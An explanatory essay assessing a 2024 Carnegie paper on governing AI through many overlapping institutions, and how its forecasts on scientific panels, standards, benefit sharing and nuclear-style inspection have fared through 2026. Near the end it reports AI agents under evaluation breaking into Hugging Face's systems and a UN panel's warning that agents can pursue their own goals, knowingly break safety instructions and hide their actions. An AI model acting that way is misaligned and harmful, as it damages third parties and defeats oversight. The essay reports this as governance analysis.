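# Carnegie's 2024 Case for a Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence

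## What does the Carnegie paper argue, and what was it answering?

*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* is a working paper on how states, companies and international organisations might govern AI across borders. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, which released it in March 2024. They predict that the world will end up with many overlapping institutions for AI rather than one global agency, and argue that many institutions suit AI better than one would. Political scientists call such a set of institutions, with none in authority over the others, a regime complex.

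### The call for a single agency

The Carnegie paper was answering an idea from OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post published on 22 May 2023. In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of the company's founders, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and watches for breaches of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

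The founders sketched a counterpart for AI with authority over any project that crossed a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how far they deployed a model. Tracking computing power and energy use would make this more practical. Before any international body existed, companies could voluntarily adopt parts of the scheme, and individual countries could follow.

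Three weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea. According to Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023), he said he would be "favorable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but pointed out that only member states could create one. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, also supported it. Over the following months, others proposed different templates, including the UN's climate science panel and its civil aviation agency.

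OpenAI's founders were asking for less than "an IAEA for AI" suggests. They wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. Models below the threshold would need no licences or audits. Such an agency could be part of a regime complex, so an argument against one body with general authority over AI doesn't automatically count against an inspectorate for the most powerful systems. Klein and Patrick have to argue against that inspectorate separately, in their discussion of security.

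By Klein and Patrick's account, the search for a single institution had faded within a year. Their main evidence is *Governing AI for Humanity*, the interim report that the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI released in December 2023. Guterres had appointed this group of 39 experts himself. They left open how closely the institutions of AI governance should link up, but took for granted that there would be several, and they wrote that the UN "cannot and should not seek to be the sole arbiter". As Klein and Patrick relate it, the experts also:

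- envisaged a standing scientific institution;
- drew attention to the pressure to turn broad principles into common standards;
- wanted poorer countries to get computing power, data and existing models;
- suggested a "techno-prudential model" for AI, after the Financial Stability Board, the G20 body that watches for dangers to the world's financial system.

Klein and Patrick add two further signs. The signatories of the declaration from Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in November 2023 spoke of working through existing forums, and the director of the White House science office remarked that different forums were taking on different aspects of the problem. Those statements are weak evidence because they would fit almost any outcome. Stronger evidence is that Guterres's own appointees took several institutions as their starting point only months after he had endorsed a single one.

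### Where the idea of a regime complex comes from

Raustiala and Victor had introduced the concept of a regime complex in 2004 in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, a study of who owns seeds, plant extracts and plant genes. For most of history nobody owned them, but during the twentieth century governments turned them into property. They made the rules in at least five places: a convention on plant breeders' rights, the UN's food agency, a network of crop research centres with gene banks, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, and the Convention on Biological Diversity. When two of these conflicted, no agreed rule settled which took precedence. Raustiala and Victor called the result a regime complex, "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area".

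They also expected governments in a regime complex to take each question to whichever forum favoured them, a practice known as forum shopping. They expected rules to contradict one another, and diplomats to cover the contradictions with broad wording and leave the details to whoever had to implement the rules.

Klein and Patrick cite Alter and Raustiala's *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (2018) for their definition of a regime complex. Alter and Raustiala treat the lack of hierarchy as the feature that produces all the others. Inside a country, a court, a legislature or an election can usually settle which of two rules wins. Countries have no agreed way to settle this between them, so a decision in one forum is always open to revision or sabotage in another. Klein and Patrick write that few analysts had explicitly applied the idea to AI. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp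 were among the few who had, drawing on the same literature in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020).

Their worked example is climate change, which they take from Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*. As Klein and Patrick list them, its parts include:

- treaties, among them the Montreal Protocol on ozone and the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change;
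- a scientific panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC);
- funds, such as the Green Climate Fund and the Global Environment Facility;
- UN agencies for weather and the environment, along with the climate work of the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the regional development banks;
- small groups of states, which diplomats call minilateral, such as the G20 and the Major Economies Forum;
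- a coalition of cities (C40) and one of financial firms (the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero).

Nobody designed this as a whole, but in a 2010 draft of their article, Keohane and Victor showed how the parts affect one another. Negotiators preparing for the Copenhagen climate conference used the IPCC's findings to set their agenda. When UN talks on deforestation stalled, the World Bank went ahead with its own fund. And some studies found that the Montreal Protocol, which governments wrote to protect the ozone layer, had done more to cut warming gases than the Kyoto Protocol, which they wrote for that purpose. That last case is probably the best argument for a regime complex, since a single climate agency might never have considered using an ozone treaty to cut warming gases.

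Klein and Patrick also name cyberspace, as a warning. There, discord among the major powers produced extreme fragmentation.

### The picture in early 2024

The paper's survey of AI governance is a snapshot of the months before publication. Four jurisdictions dominate the national part.

The European Parliament had just passed the EU's AI Act, which puts stricter duties on riskier uses, backs them with fines, and bans some uses, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Most of its provisions would apply only two years after it entered into force. China also had binding rules on algorithms, synthetic content and generative AI. Klein and Patrick thought these rules were meant to control information rather than protect individuals, and noted that officials were already relaxing some of them for fear of holding back industry. The United States relied on voluntary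 safeguards from seven companies and on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which mostly told government agencies to prepare assessments and recommendations. India had a national strategy from 2018 and a proposed law, and hoped to offer Global South countries an alternative model, though the form of that model was still unclear.

On the international side there was already a good deal to survey:

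| Date | Initiative | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OECD AI Principles | OECD, mostly rich democracies | Shared principles |
| June 2020 | Global Partnership on AI | 29 countries by early 2024 | Research reports |
| 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | All 193 members at the time | Ethical guidance, which the United States had not adopted after rejoining in 2023 |
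| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | China | Proposal announced by Xi Jinping |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima Process | G7 | Principles and a code of conduct for developers |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | 28 countries, including China | Declaration and a plan for a report on the state of AI science |
| December 2023 | UN advisory body | 39 experts | Interim report |

None of these were binding, and the one binding treaty in prospect, from the Council of Europe, was still a draft. But a fair part of a regime complex for AI already existed when Klein and Patrick predicted one, so their prediction was less bold than their claim that a regime complex was a good way to govern the technology.

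### Three reasons for many institutions, and two drawbacks

Klein and Patrick give three reasons why a decentralised approach is "well-suited to AI".

One argument for a regime complex is division of labour. Policymakers need to understand the science, widen access to the technology and regulate its military use, all at once, and one institution seems unlikely to be good at everything. This is sensible, though it supports specialisation more than the absence of hierarchy, since a single agency could have specialised departments.

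Another advantage is selective membership, which lets governments choose participants to fit the issue. Some issues need the whole UN. Others may only be manageable among states that share values, have relevant AI capabilities or can move quickly. Still others need a multistakeholder body, where companies and civil society groups are formal members alongside governments. This would be much harder for a single agency, because a body open to every state can't easily exclude some.

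The last reason is that a regime complex can make progress without treaties. Klein and Patrick expect that negotiating and ratifying conventions will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. Governments can instead start with declarations and voluntary norms, let existing organisations incorporate them, and revise them as the technology changes. This reason depends more on current politics than the other two, and it would be much weaker if the major powers came to want a treaty.

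Klein and Patrick admit that with no institution in charge, or even a "high-level conductor", initiatives can duplicate one another, leave gaps and make it harder to hold governments to account. Their remedy is for countries to negotiate shared principles and norms from the outset. This looks weak on the paper's own evidence. Klein and Patrick later point out that the G7, the OECD, UNESCO, the G20, China and the Bletchley countries had all already endorsed principles in much the same terms ("ethical", "trustworthy", "human-centered"), while domestic rules were moving apart.

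The other drawback is rivalry, since dissatisfied states can go forum shopping or set up their own bodies to undermine the existing ones. Morse and Keohane (2014) named this second tactic in *Contested multilateralism*, which describes how coalitions unhappy with an institution challenge its rules by threatening to leave, voicing complaints and building alternatives. Klein and Patrick think it especially common between adversaries such as the United States and China. They don't claim to have a cure, but they say policymakers can temper the competition by including more countries on some issues, and they call Britain's decision to invite China to Bletchley "prudent". They don't quite address how the freedom to choose members, which they count as an advantage, also lets rivals form competing clubs.

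### Four functions, from easiest to hardest

Klein and Patrick divide the work of governing AI into four functions. For each function, they test the institutions that people had proposed as models, from the IPCC and the aviation and shipping agencies to vaccine funds and the IAEA, and find that each fits poorly in important respects. They also forecast how hard each function will be to perform.

1. **Building scientific understanding.** This is the immediate priority and the likeliest to succeed soon, because it is more technical than political. They expect the world to "move briskly" towards an authoritative scientific body.
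2. **Setting standards and harmonising regulations.** This will take longer, since the major players differ in political culture and values. They foresee some countries, perhaps Western ones, adopting stricter standards than the UN's.
3. **Sharing access and benefits.** They expect this to be fraught, given the Global South's distrust of rich countries and companies' concern for their intellectual property. Competition between the West and China and Russia may, however, give poorer countries some leverage.
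4. **Promoting collective security.** Broad agreement on preventing malicious and destabilising uses is the hardest of all. Countries may have to begin with codes of conduct, voluntary export controls and confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps such as hotlines that lower the risk of conflict by misunderstanding.

Klein and Patrick state only the two ends of this ranking explicitly. The order of their discussion suggests that sharing benefits will be harder than agreeing on standards, but they never say so. They also make an exception within security, where they think broad cooperation may be easier on early warning and crisis preparedness than on other issues.

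### Forecast, recommendation and the missing yardstick

The paper mixes forecasts with recommendations, and the verbs are the best guide to which is which. Klein and Patrick forecast that the world "will likely see the emergence of something less elegant" than a single institution, and that AI governance will inevitably involve some fragmentation. In recommending what to do, they say the regime complex "should" fulfil four functions and countries "must" negotiate shared principles. Some sentences can be read as both, such as the claim that AI's complexities "necessitate multiple institutions", which could mean that events will produce these institutions or that good policy requires them.

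Counting the institutions created since the paper appeared can confirm its forecast but not its judgement. Many institutions may still govern AI badly, and there could also be many because governments tried and failed to agree on something better.

To test the judgement one would need a standard of success, and Klein and Patrick don't supply one. They hope for an "effective, stable, and coherent" system without defining how effective or how coherent it would have to be. This is a surprising gap, since the literature they cite offers a standard. Keohane and Victor proposed six criteria in their 2010 draft:

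- coherence, meaning that the parts reinforce rather than obstruct one another;
- accountability, meaning that someone can judge the participants against a standard and penalise them for falling short;
- effectiveness, which takes both suitable rules and reasonable compliance with them;
- determinacy, meaning that people can readily tell what the rules require;
- sustainability, meaning that only a large shock would overturn the arrangement;
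- epistemic quality, meaning that the rules fit the science and that officials can revise them.

Keohane and Victor made their support for regime complexes conditional on these criteria. They thought a comprehensive regime would probably be superior if governments could build one that was legitimate, adaptive and effective. They argued that a good regime complex beats any politically feasible comprehensive regime, which is a weaker claim than saying that many institutions suit a problem better than one. When they applied the criteria to the climate arrangements of 1997 to 2008, they gave high marks on none of the six. In the published version, they saw "little reason for optimism" that the emerging complex would cut emissions fast enough to hold warming to two degrees. Klein and Patrick chose this complex to show what a regime complex looks like, although its leading analysts expected it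 to fall short.

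## How have its ideas on scientific advice and common standards fared?

### The climate panel as a model

Klein and Patrick also drew on climate change for their main model of scientific advice, the function they expected to make progress first. That model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), dates from 1988, has 195 member states and does no research of its own. It elects a bureau of scientists, who pick each assessment's authors. These authors draft chapters from published studies, revise them after outside experts comment, and send the second draft to both experts and governments for review. Governments then submit final edits and meet to approve the text. Thousands of scientists take part, and each round takes six to seven years.

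Klein and Patrick liked the IPCC's policy neutrality, meaning that it assesses the science without telling governments what to do. They thought an AI panel with the same rule would cause fewer disputes, because governments regulate AI so differently, and would be more likely to be trusted by people who are suspicious of major powers and technology companies. They also doubted that anyone yet knew enough about AI's effects to recommend policies. Politics still affects the IPCC, however, because governments have to approve its summaries. Oweke writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that this has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

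Their main objection was speed, since a report on AI that took six years would be out of date on arrival. They accepted that a quicker process would have to sacrifice some inclusiveness, and suggested several changes to the IPCC model:

- separate panels for different aspects of AI, like the three that assess the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol;
- a clearinghouse for information about advanced civilian AI research, like the one that tracks genetically modified organisms under the Cartagena Protocol;
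- real-time warnings of new dangers, as the Financial Stability Board provides for finance, with an agreed way of classifying risks;
- standing arrangements with technology companies for access to their latest models.

Carnegie's 2024 paper described the most likely route to scientific advice on AI as turning the report on AI science that governments had commissioned at Bletchley into a permanent institution. The report continued without becoming one, and the UN set up its own panel.

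### Two scientific bodies instead of one

The Bletchley project became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, Bengio takes advice from a panel with seats for the UN, the OECD, the EU and the 30 nations invited to Bletchley. The UK government (2024) also published principles under which the writers should explain where experts disagree and may record dissenting views.

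The report's institutional support is less secure. Kahl (2026) recounts in *One Expert, Many Seats* that Britain decided in 2025 to pay for the report's researchers and writers through a £720,000 contract with Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. Britain awarded the contract without competition, partly because Bengio chaired the report. His last documented term as chair ended on 31 March 2026, and Kahl found no renewal.

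The UN Scientific Panel has a firmer legal basis. The UN advisory body proposed it in 2024, and governments committed to it that September in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025. But in February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The panel first met on 3 March and elected Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

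| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Two UN agencies, 1988 | Governments at Bletchley, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Who writes | Scientists chosen by an elected bureau | Writers chosen by the chair | 40 experts appointed by the Assembly |
| Role of governments | Review drafts and approve the result | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members |
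| Full reports | Every six to seven years | 2025 and 2026 | Yearly |

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers AI's opportunities, risks and effects outside the military. According to its *FAQ*, the panel can issue thematic briefs and set up working groups, but it can't make rules or prescribe policy, and the UN doesn't review or approve its findings.

This independence came out of a disagreement. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes that these countries wanted governments to have a link to the panel's administration and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments also couldn't agree on rules of procedure, so the resolution left them out and the panel has to write its own. This spares it the slow approval process that Klein and Patrick worried about, but also gives governments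 less stake in its findings. Oweke argues that a panel too isolated from governments can become irrelevant to them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after it first met. The experts said that governments need evidence to act, but that by the time they have it, it may be too late. They found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and that institutions for independent assessment "remain embryonic". They made no policy recommendations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

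The forecast that science would move first looks sound, and the neutrality that Klein and Patrick recommended has survived, but they didn't expect two bodies with overlapping subjects. So far the overlap seems fairly harmless. At a forum that Tanner and colleagues describe, participants saw the two bodies' reports converging on many of the same risks, including job losses and biosecurity. But Bengio chaired one body and co-chairs the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people led them.

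### The dispute over independence

Klein and Patrick foresaw that any such panel would be difficult to staff. Private companies lead AI research, so a panel needs people, perhaps many, who know the companies' work. But governments will use the panel's findings to help decide how to regulate those companies.

By Oweke's count, four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. CTV News named Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft among the nominees. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

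A week after the preliminary report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had published no declarations of its members' interests. The panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. They also criticised the panel for smoothing over disagreements, and for relying on evidence from AI developers after warning that developers assess their own systems. They said none of this proved the panel had been captured. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

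The dispute intensified in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses.

The panel defends itself by pointing to its procedures. According to its *FAQ*, members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Kahl adds that candidates' declarations were checked before nomination, with safeguards such as recusal where necessary, and considers this a good example. These safeguards make the charge of carelessness hard to sustain, but outsiders still can't judge how well they work. Tucker and colleagues want published declarations and a standing committee on conflicts of interest. The IPCC, the model Klein and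 Patrick started from, has such a committee but keeps individual disclosures confidential, so full publication would go further than the IPCC does.

### What the panel still lacks

The most serious gap is access to models. The panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, and it has no right to examine a company's unreleased systems. Governments with frontier companies have better access. According to Tanner and colleagues, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, several of which explicitly cover testing before release. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme that gives the US government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. Klein and Patrick wanted an international body to have standing arrangements of this kind. Without them, the panel will probably keep relying on developers'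 own evidence.

The mandate also doesn't include a clearinghouse. An annual report can describe what laboratories have published but can do little about what they choose not to publish, which was a large part of the reason for wanting a clearinghouse.

There has been some progress on warnings. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to the incident. The panel announced the brief on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), and said the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.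 It did not predict a severe loss of control. The brief came about two months after the breach, which is quick for the UN, but real-time warnings would need staff watching for incidents and a shared scale for rating them.

The lack of separate panels is the smallest omission, because the UN panel can create working groups itself but can't give itself access to companies' models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested working groups that would report twice a year and contribute to an annual summary.

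### Aviation, shipping and the case against a standards agency

People most often proposed the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), both UN agencies, as models for common standards. ICAO sets technical standards for flying and audits how its 193 member states apply them, but it doesn't audit airlines. It publishes its safety audits but shares security audits only among members. Member states can suspend the voting power of a country that doesn't comply, and are all expected to bar airlines that break the rules from their airspace. The IMO does similar work for shipping but has much less power. Its audits became compulsory only in 2016, and it can't settle disputes or enforce its rules.

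AI companies, like airlines, work across borders, and common rules would stop them from moving to wherever the rules are weakest. Klein and Patrick accept this argument for common rules but raise three objections.

One argument against a single standards body is that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to aviation, so no one body could write standards for all its uses. The proposed alternative is to make existing organisations competent in AI, with the World Health Organization covering health and ICAO covering aircraft. This argument is persuasive for ordinary applications, but less so for the most capable general-purpose models, whose dangers aren't confined to one sector.

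Their second objection is that ICAO and the IMO are intergovernmental, while private companies dominate AI. They point to the International Labour Organization, where each country sends two delegates for the government, one for employers and one for workers. This seems to be an argument about how to design an agency more than an argument against having one, since the Labour Organization is a treaty body with 187 member states.

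The Carnegie paper's last objection is that both agencies rest on near-universal treaties. It repeats its doubts about treaties for AI, citing the West's rivalry with China and Russia and the difficulty of ratification in the United States.

### A small club whose rules spread

Their alternative was for the UN to set a floor while a smaller group of market democracies adopted stricter rules and then tried to spread them. The precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It works in steps:

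1. The Task Force sets standards for countries' laws and supervision.
2. It examines countries against those standards and publicly lists the ones that fall short.
3. Banks reduce their business with listed countries, which gives those governments a reason to change their laws.

None of this is based on a treaty, but the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council have since accepted the standards. Klein and Patrick suggested that a similar body could rate countries on AI and discourage companies from operating or investing in countries with low standards. As a start, the G7 could check how governments were implementing its Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers.

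The analogy is weakest at the third step. Banks have reason to avoid a listed country because dealing with it can bring them trouble elsewhere. An AI company might instead be attracted by lax rules, and Klein and Patrick themselves warn about companies moving to places with weak standards. Poor ratings would hurt low-standard countries only if someone controlled something they needed, such as chips, cloud computing or access to leading models, and was willing to withhold it.

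They also worried that rivals would copy the method. China has since launched its own organisation, WAICO, which 29 countries agreed to establish in July 2026.

### The record on standards

The Hiroshima code did get a monitoring scheme, though a much gentler one than the Task Force's. In February 2025 the OECD opened a framework under which companies voluntarily publish answers to questions about how they manage risks. It covers companies rather than countries and gives no ratings. It is closer to some softer precedents that Klein and Patrick also mention, such as countries' reports on their own climate measures under the Paris Agreement. Governments updated the framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the texts G7 leaders issued at their June summit in Évian didn't mention the Hiroshima process.

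The Council of Europe finished its AI convention in 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. Negotiators disagreed over whether it should cover private companies, and compromised. Governments must apply its duties to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government can either apply the same duties or address the risks through its own measures. The convention is therefore binding in form, but it gives governments considerable discretion over how to treat private companies, which is the question that matters most for AI developers.

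The Global Partnership on AI, which its founders once imagined as an IPCC for AI, merged into the OECD's work in July 2024. The merger slightly simplified the regime complex and is consistent with Klein and Patrick's doubts about whether the partnership could become authoritative.

Carnegie's 2024 paper predicted that technical standards would be relatively straightforward, but progress has been slower than that suggests. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of two European standards organisations, develops standards meant to support the EU's AI Act. Tanner and colleagues report that participants at their forum counted the approval of its first standard as a "win" of summer 2026. That approval came more than two years after the European Parliament passed the Act. Meanwhile, the EU delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. Forum participants also thought that the United States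 and China might split over standards for AI agents.

The AI summits were the broadest attempt to bring governments together, but the list of signatories kept changing. China signed the declaration at Bletchley in 2023 but did not join the ministerial statement in Seoul in May 2024. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025. A year later in New Delhi, both the United States and China endorsed a declaration, but its commitments were voluntary. The summits never had the fairly steady membership that a group of countries needs before it can press its rules on others.

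None of these schemes has consequences like the Task Force's. The EU can fine companies under its AI Act, but those fines come from one jurisdiction's law, not from a club's ratings. The United States may have the leverage a club would need. In June 2026, as Tucker and colleagues recount, an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. Washington also leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories concerned with supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Many of them want assurances that they will keep their access to American models. So far, though, Pax Silica has focused on securing supplies and promoting growth, and it has no ratings for AI safety.

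### The UN's Global Dialogue

Klein and Patrick expected the UN to foster discussion of norms but doubted that it would get far beyond the lowest common denominator. The UN Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly created in the same resolution as the UN Scientific Panel, is the main test of this. It has no power to regulate. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries.

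The consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most others put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty.

The session's main product was a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, which came out in September. As the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page sets out, they saw "emerging convergence" in four areas:

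- AI holds great promise, but its opportunities have to be weighed against its risks;
- gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI, so poorer countries need investment and cooperation;
- human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life;
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Hardly anyone would object to these, and none of them commits a government to anything specific. The co-chairs also acknowledged continuing differences over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". On substance, the pessimistic forecast has been right so far. The meeting was valuable more for who attended, and some participants in the forum that Tanner and colleagues describe saw it as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance.

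The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task because a summary by the co-chairs won't be enough this time. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. Those will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The General Assembly has not yet authorised a third session.

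## How have its ideas on sharing benefits and limiting dangers fared?

The governments' priority before the UN Global Dialogue was capacity building, which is part of what Klein and Patrick call sharing access and benefits. When they wrote, about 2.6 billion people had no internet connection, and a few advanced economies dominated AI development. They examined two models for spreading AI more widely.

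### Vaccines or reactors

One model for sharing AI's benefits comes from global health. Gavi, founded in 2000 by the Gates Foundation, the World Health Organization, UNICEF and the World Bank, makes vaccines more affordable for poor countries by negotiating prices with manufacturers or sharing costs with governments. Its advance funding kept manufacturers producing the malaria vaccine. The Global Fund, founded in 2002, pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Countries write their own proposals after consulting at home, and national and international health bodies carry out the work. A similar AI fund would let recipients choose how to spend the money, so one government might buy computing power for local firms while another collected better data.

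The other model is Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to sharing equipment, materials and knowledge. In return, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. The agency also keeps a bank of low-enriched uranium for members that can't get fuel elsewhere, if they have safeguards in place. The AI equivalent would offer chips, models or money to countries that met safety standards and gave up certain uses.

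Klein and Patrick expected AI to fall between vaccines and nuclear technology. Donors would want safeguards because AI can be destabilising in ways that vaccines can't. But the safeguards would be looser than nuclear ones because AI has a less obvious link to a catastrophic weapon.

They also saw a problem with competing suppliers. The nuclear bargain held partly because both superpowers wanted to limit the spread of weapons, so buyers could not turn to another supplier. The United States and China may never agree on conditions for AI, and China presents its development finance as free of political conditions. Strict Western conditions on safety or human rights could therefore push countries towards Chinese suppliers.

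This warning looks stronger now than it did in 2024. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have since released capable models that anyone can download, and it is hard to attach conditions to a model that a country already has. Western governments can still attach conditions to chips, cloud services and money.

### Paying for data

Companies also need more varied data from poorer countries. Klein and Patrick call collecting it "inherently extractive", even when the resulting models serve those countries better. They suggest a possible remedy modelled on the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 agreement on genetic resources. Under it, a company that wants to use a country's plants, for example, may need informed consent and a permit, and has to share the benefits through royalties, knowledge or technology. A similar agreement for AI would let governments regulate how foreign companies harvest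 data. The main obstacle they see is that there is less agreement that data belong to states than that natural resources do, as the Convention on Biological Diversity holds.

Copying is probably a bigger obstacle. Nagoya works best when someone has to collect a physical sample, but biologists can now often work from a digital gene sequence instead. The parties to the biodiversity convention responded in February 2025 with the Cali Fund. Companies that profit from sequence data are asked to contribute a small share of their profits or revenue, but payment is voluntary. A levy of this kind might suit AI better than permits would, since it is hard to tell which country's data improved a model.

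### What governments have offered

Countries quickly agreed in principle. On 21 March 2024, the day the Carnegie paper appeared, the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI that called for helping developing countries. That July, it adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity building. Both passed without a vote.

Money has been harder to find:

- **The UK-led AI for Development programme.** Britain, the United States, Canada and the Gates Foundation committed $100 million to programmes across Africa. Klein and Patrick cite it as an example of the middle course they expected, because it combines support for expertise and computing power with help in writing regulations.
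- **An American partnership with eight technology companies.** The State Department announced this in September 2024, with combined commitments of more than $100 million for access to models, training and local data.
- **A UN fund.** The Global Digital Compact asked the Secretary-General for ways to finance capacity building. In 2025 he proposed a voluntary Global Fund for AI with an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion.

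The first two figures are pledges rather than money spent, and the third is a target. By comparison, donors pledged more than $15 billion to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria for 2023 to 2025.

American policy has also moved away from aid. The United States closed its development agency, USAID, in 2025. That July, President Trump ordered a programme to promote and help finance exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications. One stated aim was to make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries. China has offered training for developing countries and made capacity building part of the case for WAICO.

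The export programme doesn't fit either of the models that Klein and Patrick examined. It is a commercial offer, and in return Washington mainly wants the buyer to choose an American supplier. Klein and Patrick were right that rivalry would give poorer countries some leverage. But that leverage is greatest for countries that can afford to buy, unlike those Gavi was set up to help.

### Why an AI inspectorate is difficult

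The nuclear comparison matters even more for security, since the IAEA was the model in the 2023 calls for a single agency. A country declares its civilian nuclear material and facilities, and IAEA inspectors visit to compare the records with what they find. They also use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. The aim is to discover whether a country is diverting material to weapons, and the agency can report a breach to the UN Security Council. Klein and Patrick think the agency's record is impressive overall, despite notable failures such as North Korea.

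They give three reasons why the model fits AI badly:

- Nuclear weapons need scarce materials and large programmes that are difficult to hide, while AI is a set of general-purpose technologies that mostly spread easily.
- Private companies lead AI development and have little financial reason to slow down.
- Nothing yet plays the part of mutually assured destruction, which eventually persuaded the United States and the Soviet Union to accept limits. The existential risk from AI was still theoretical "for now", and the two leading powers were racing each other.

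There is a good reply to the first of these, and Klein and Patrick supply much of it. They make an exception for the most advanced chips, and note that companies in the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan design and produce over 90 per cent of specialised AI hardware. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of these chips, which sit in data centres that use a lot of electricity. An inspectorate could treat them somewhat as the IAEA treats uranium:

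1. Chipmakers report who bought their advanced chips.
2. Inspectors visit large data centres and compare the chips there with the sales records.
3. Operators declare any training run above a set size and keep records that inspectors can check.
4. The developer then has to pass a safety audit before releasing the model.

This could work for large training runs, but it would work much less well after training. Once someone copies a finished model, counting chips is of little use in finding out who has it. More efficient methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, so the threshold would have to keep falling. Counting chips also doesn't show what they computed, which is why the third step matters and is probably the hardest.

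The objection about private companies is weaker than it looks, since IAEA inspectors already visit privately run nuclear plants. The political objection is much stronger, because Washington and Beijing would both have to let foreign inspectors into data centres that they regard as strategic assets.

The claim that the danger is theoretical is still fair for an existential catastrophe, but no longer for some of the behaviour that might lead to one. According to the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. The UN Scientific Panel expressed more concern in September, when it had a real incident to assess, the Hugging Face breach.

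### Export controls

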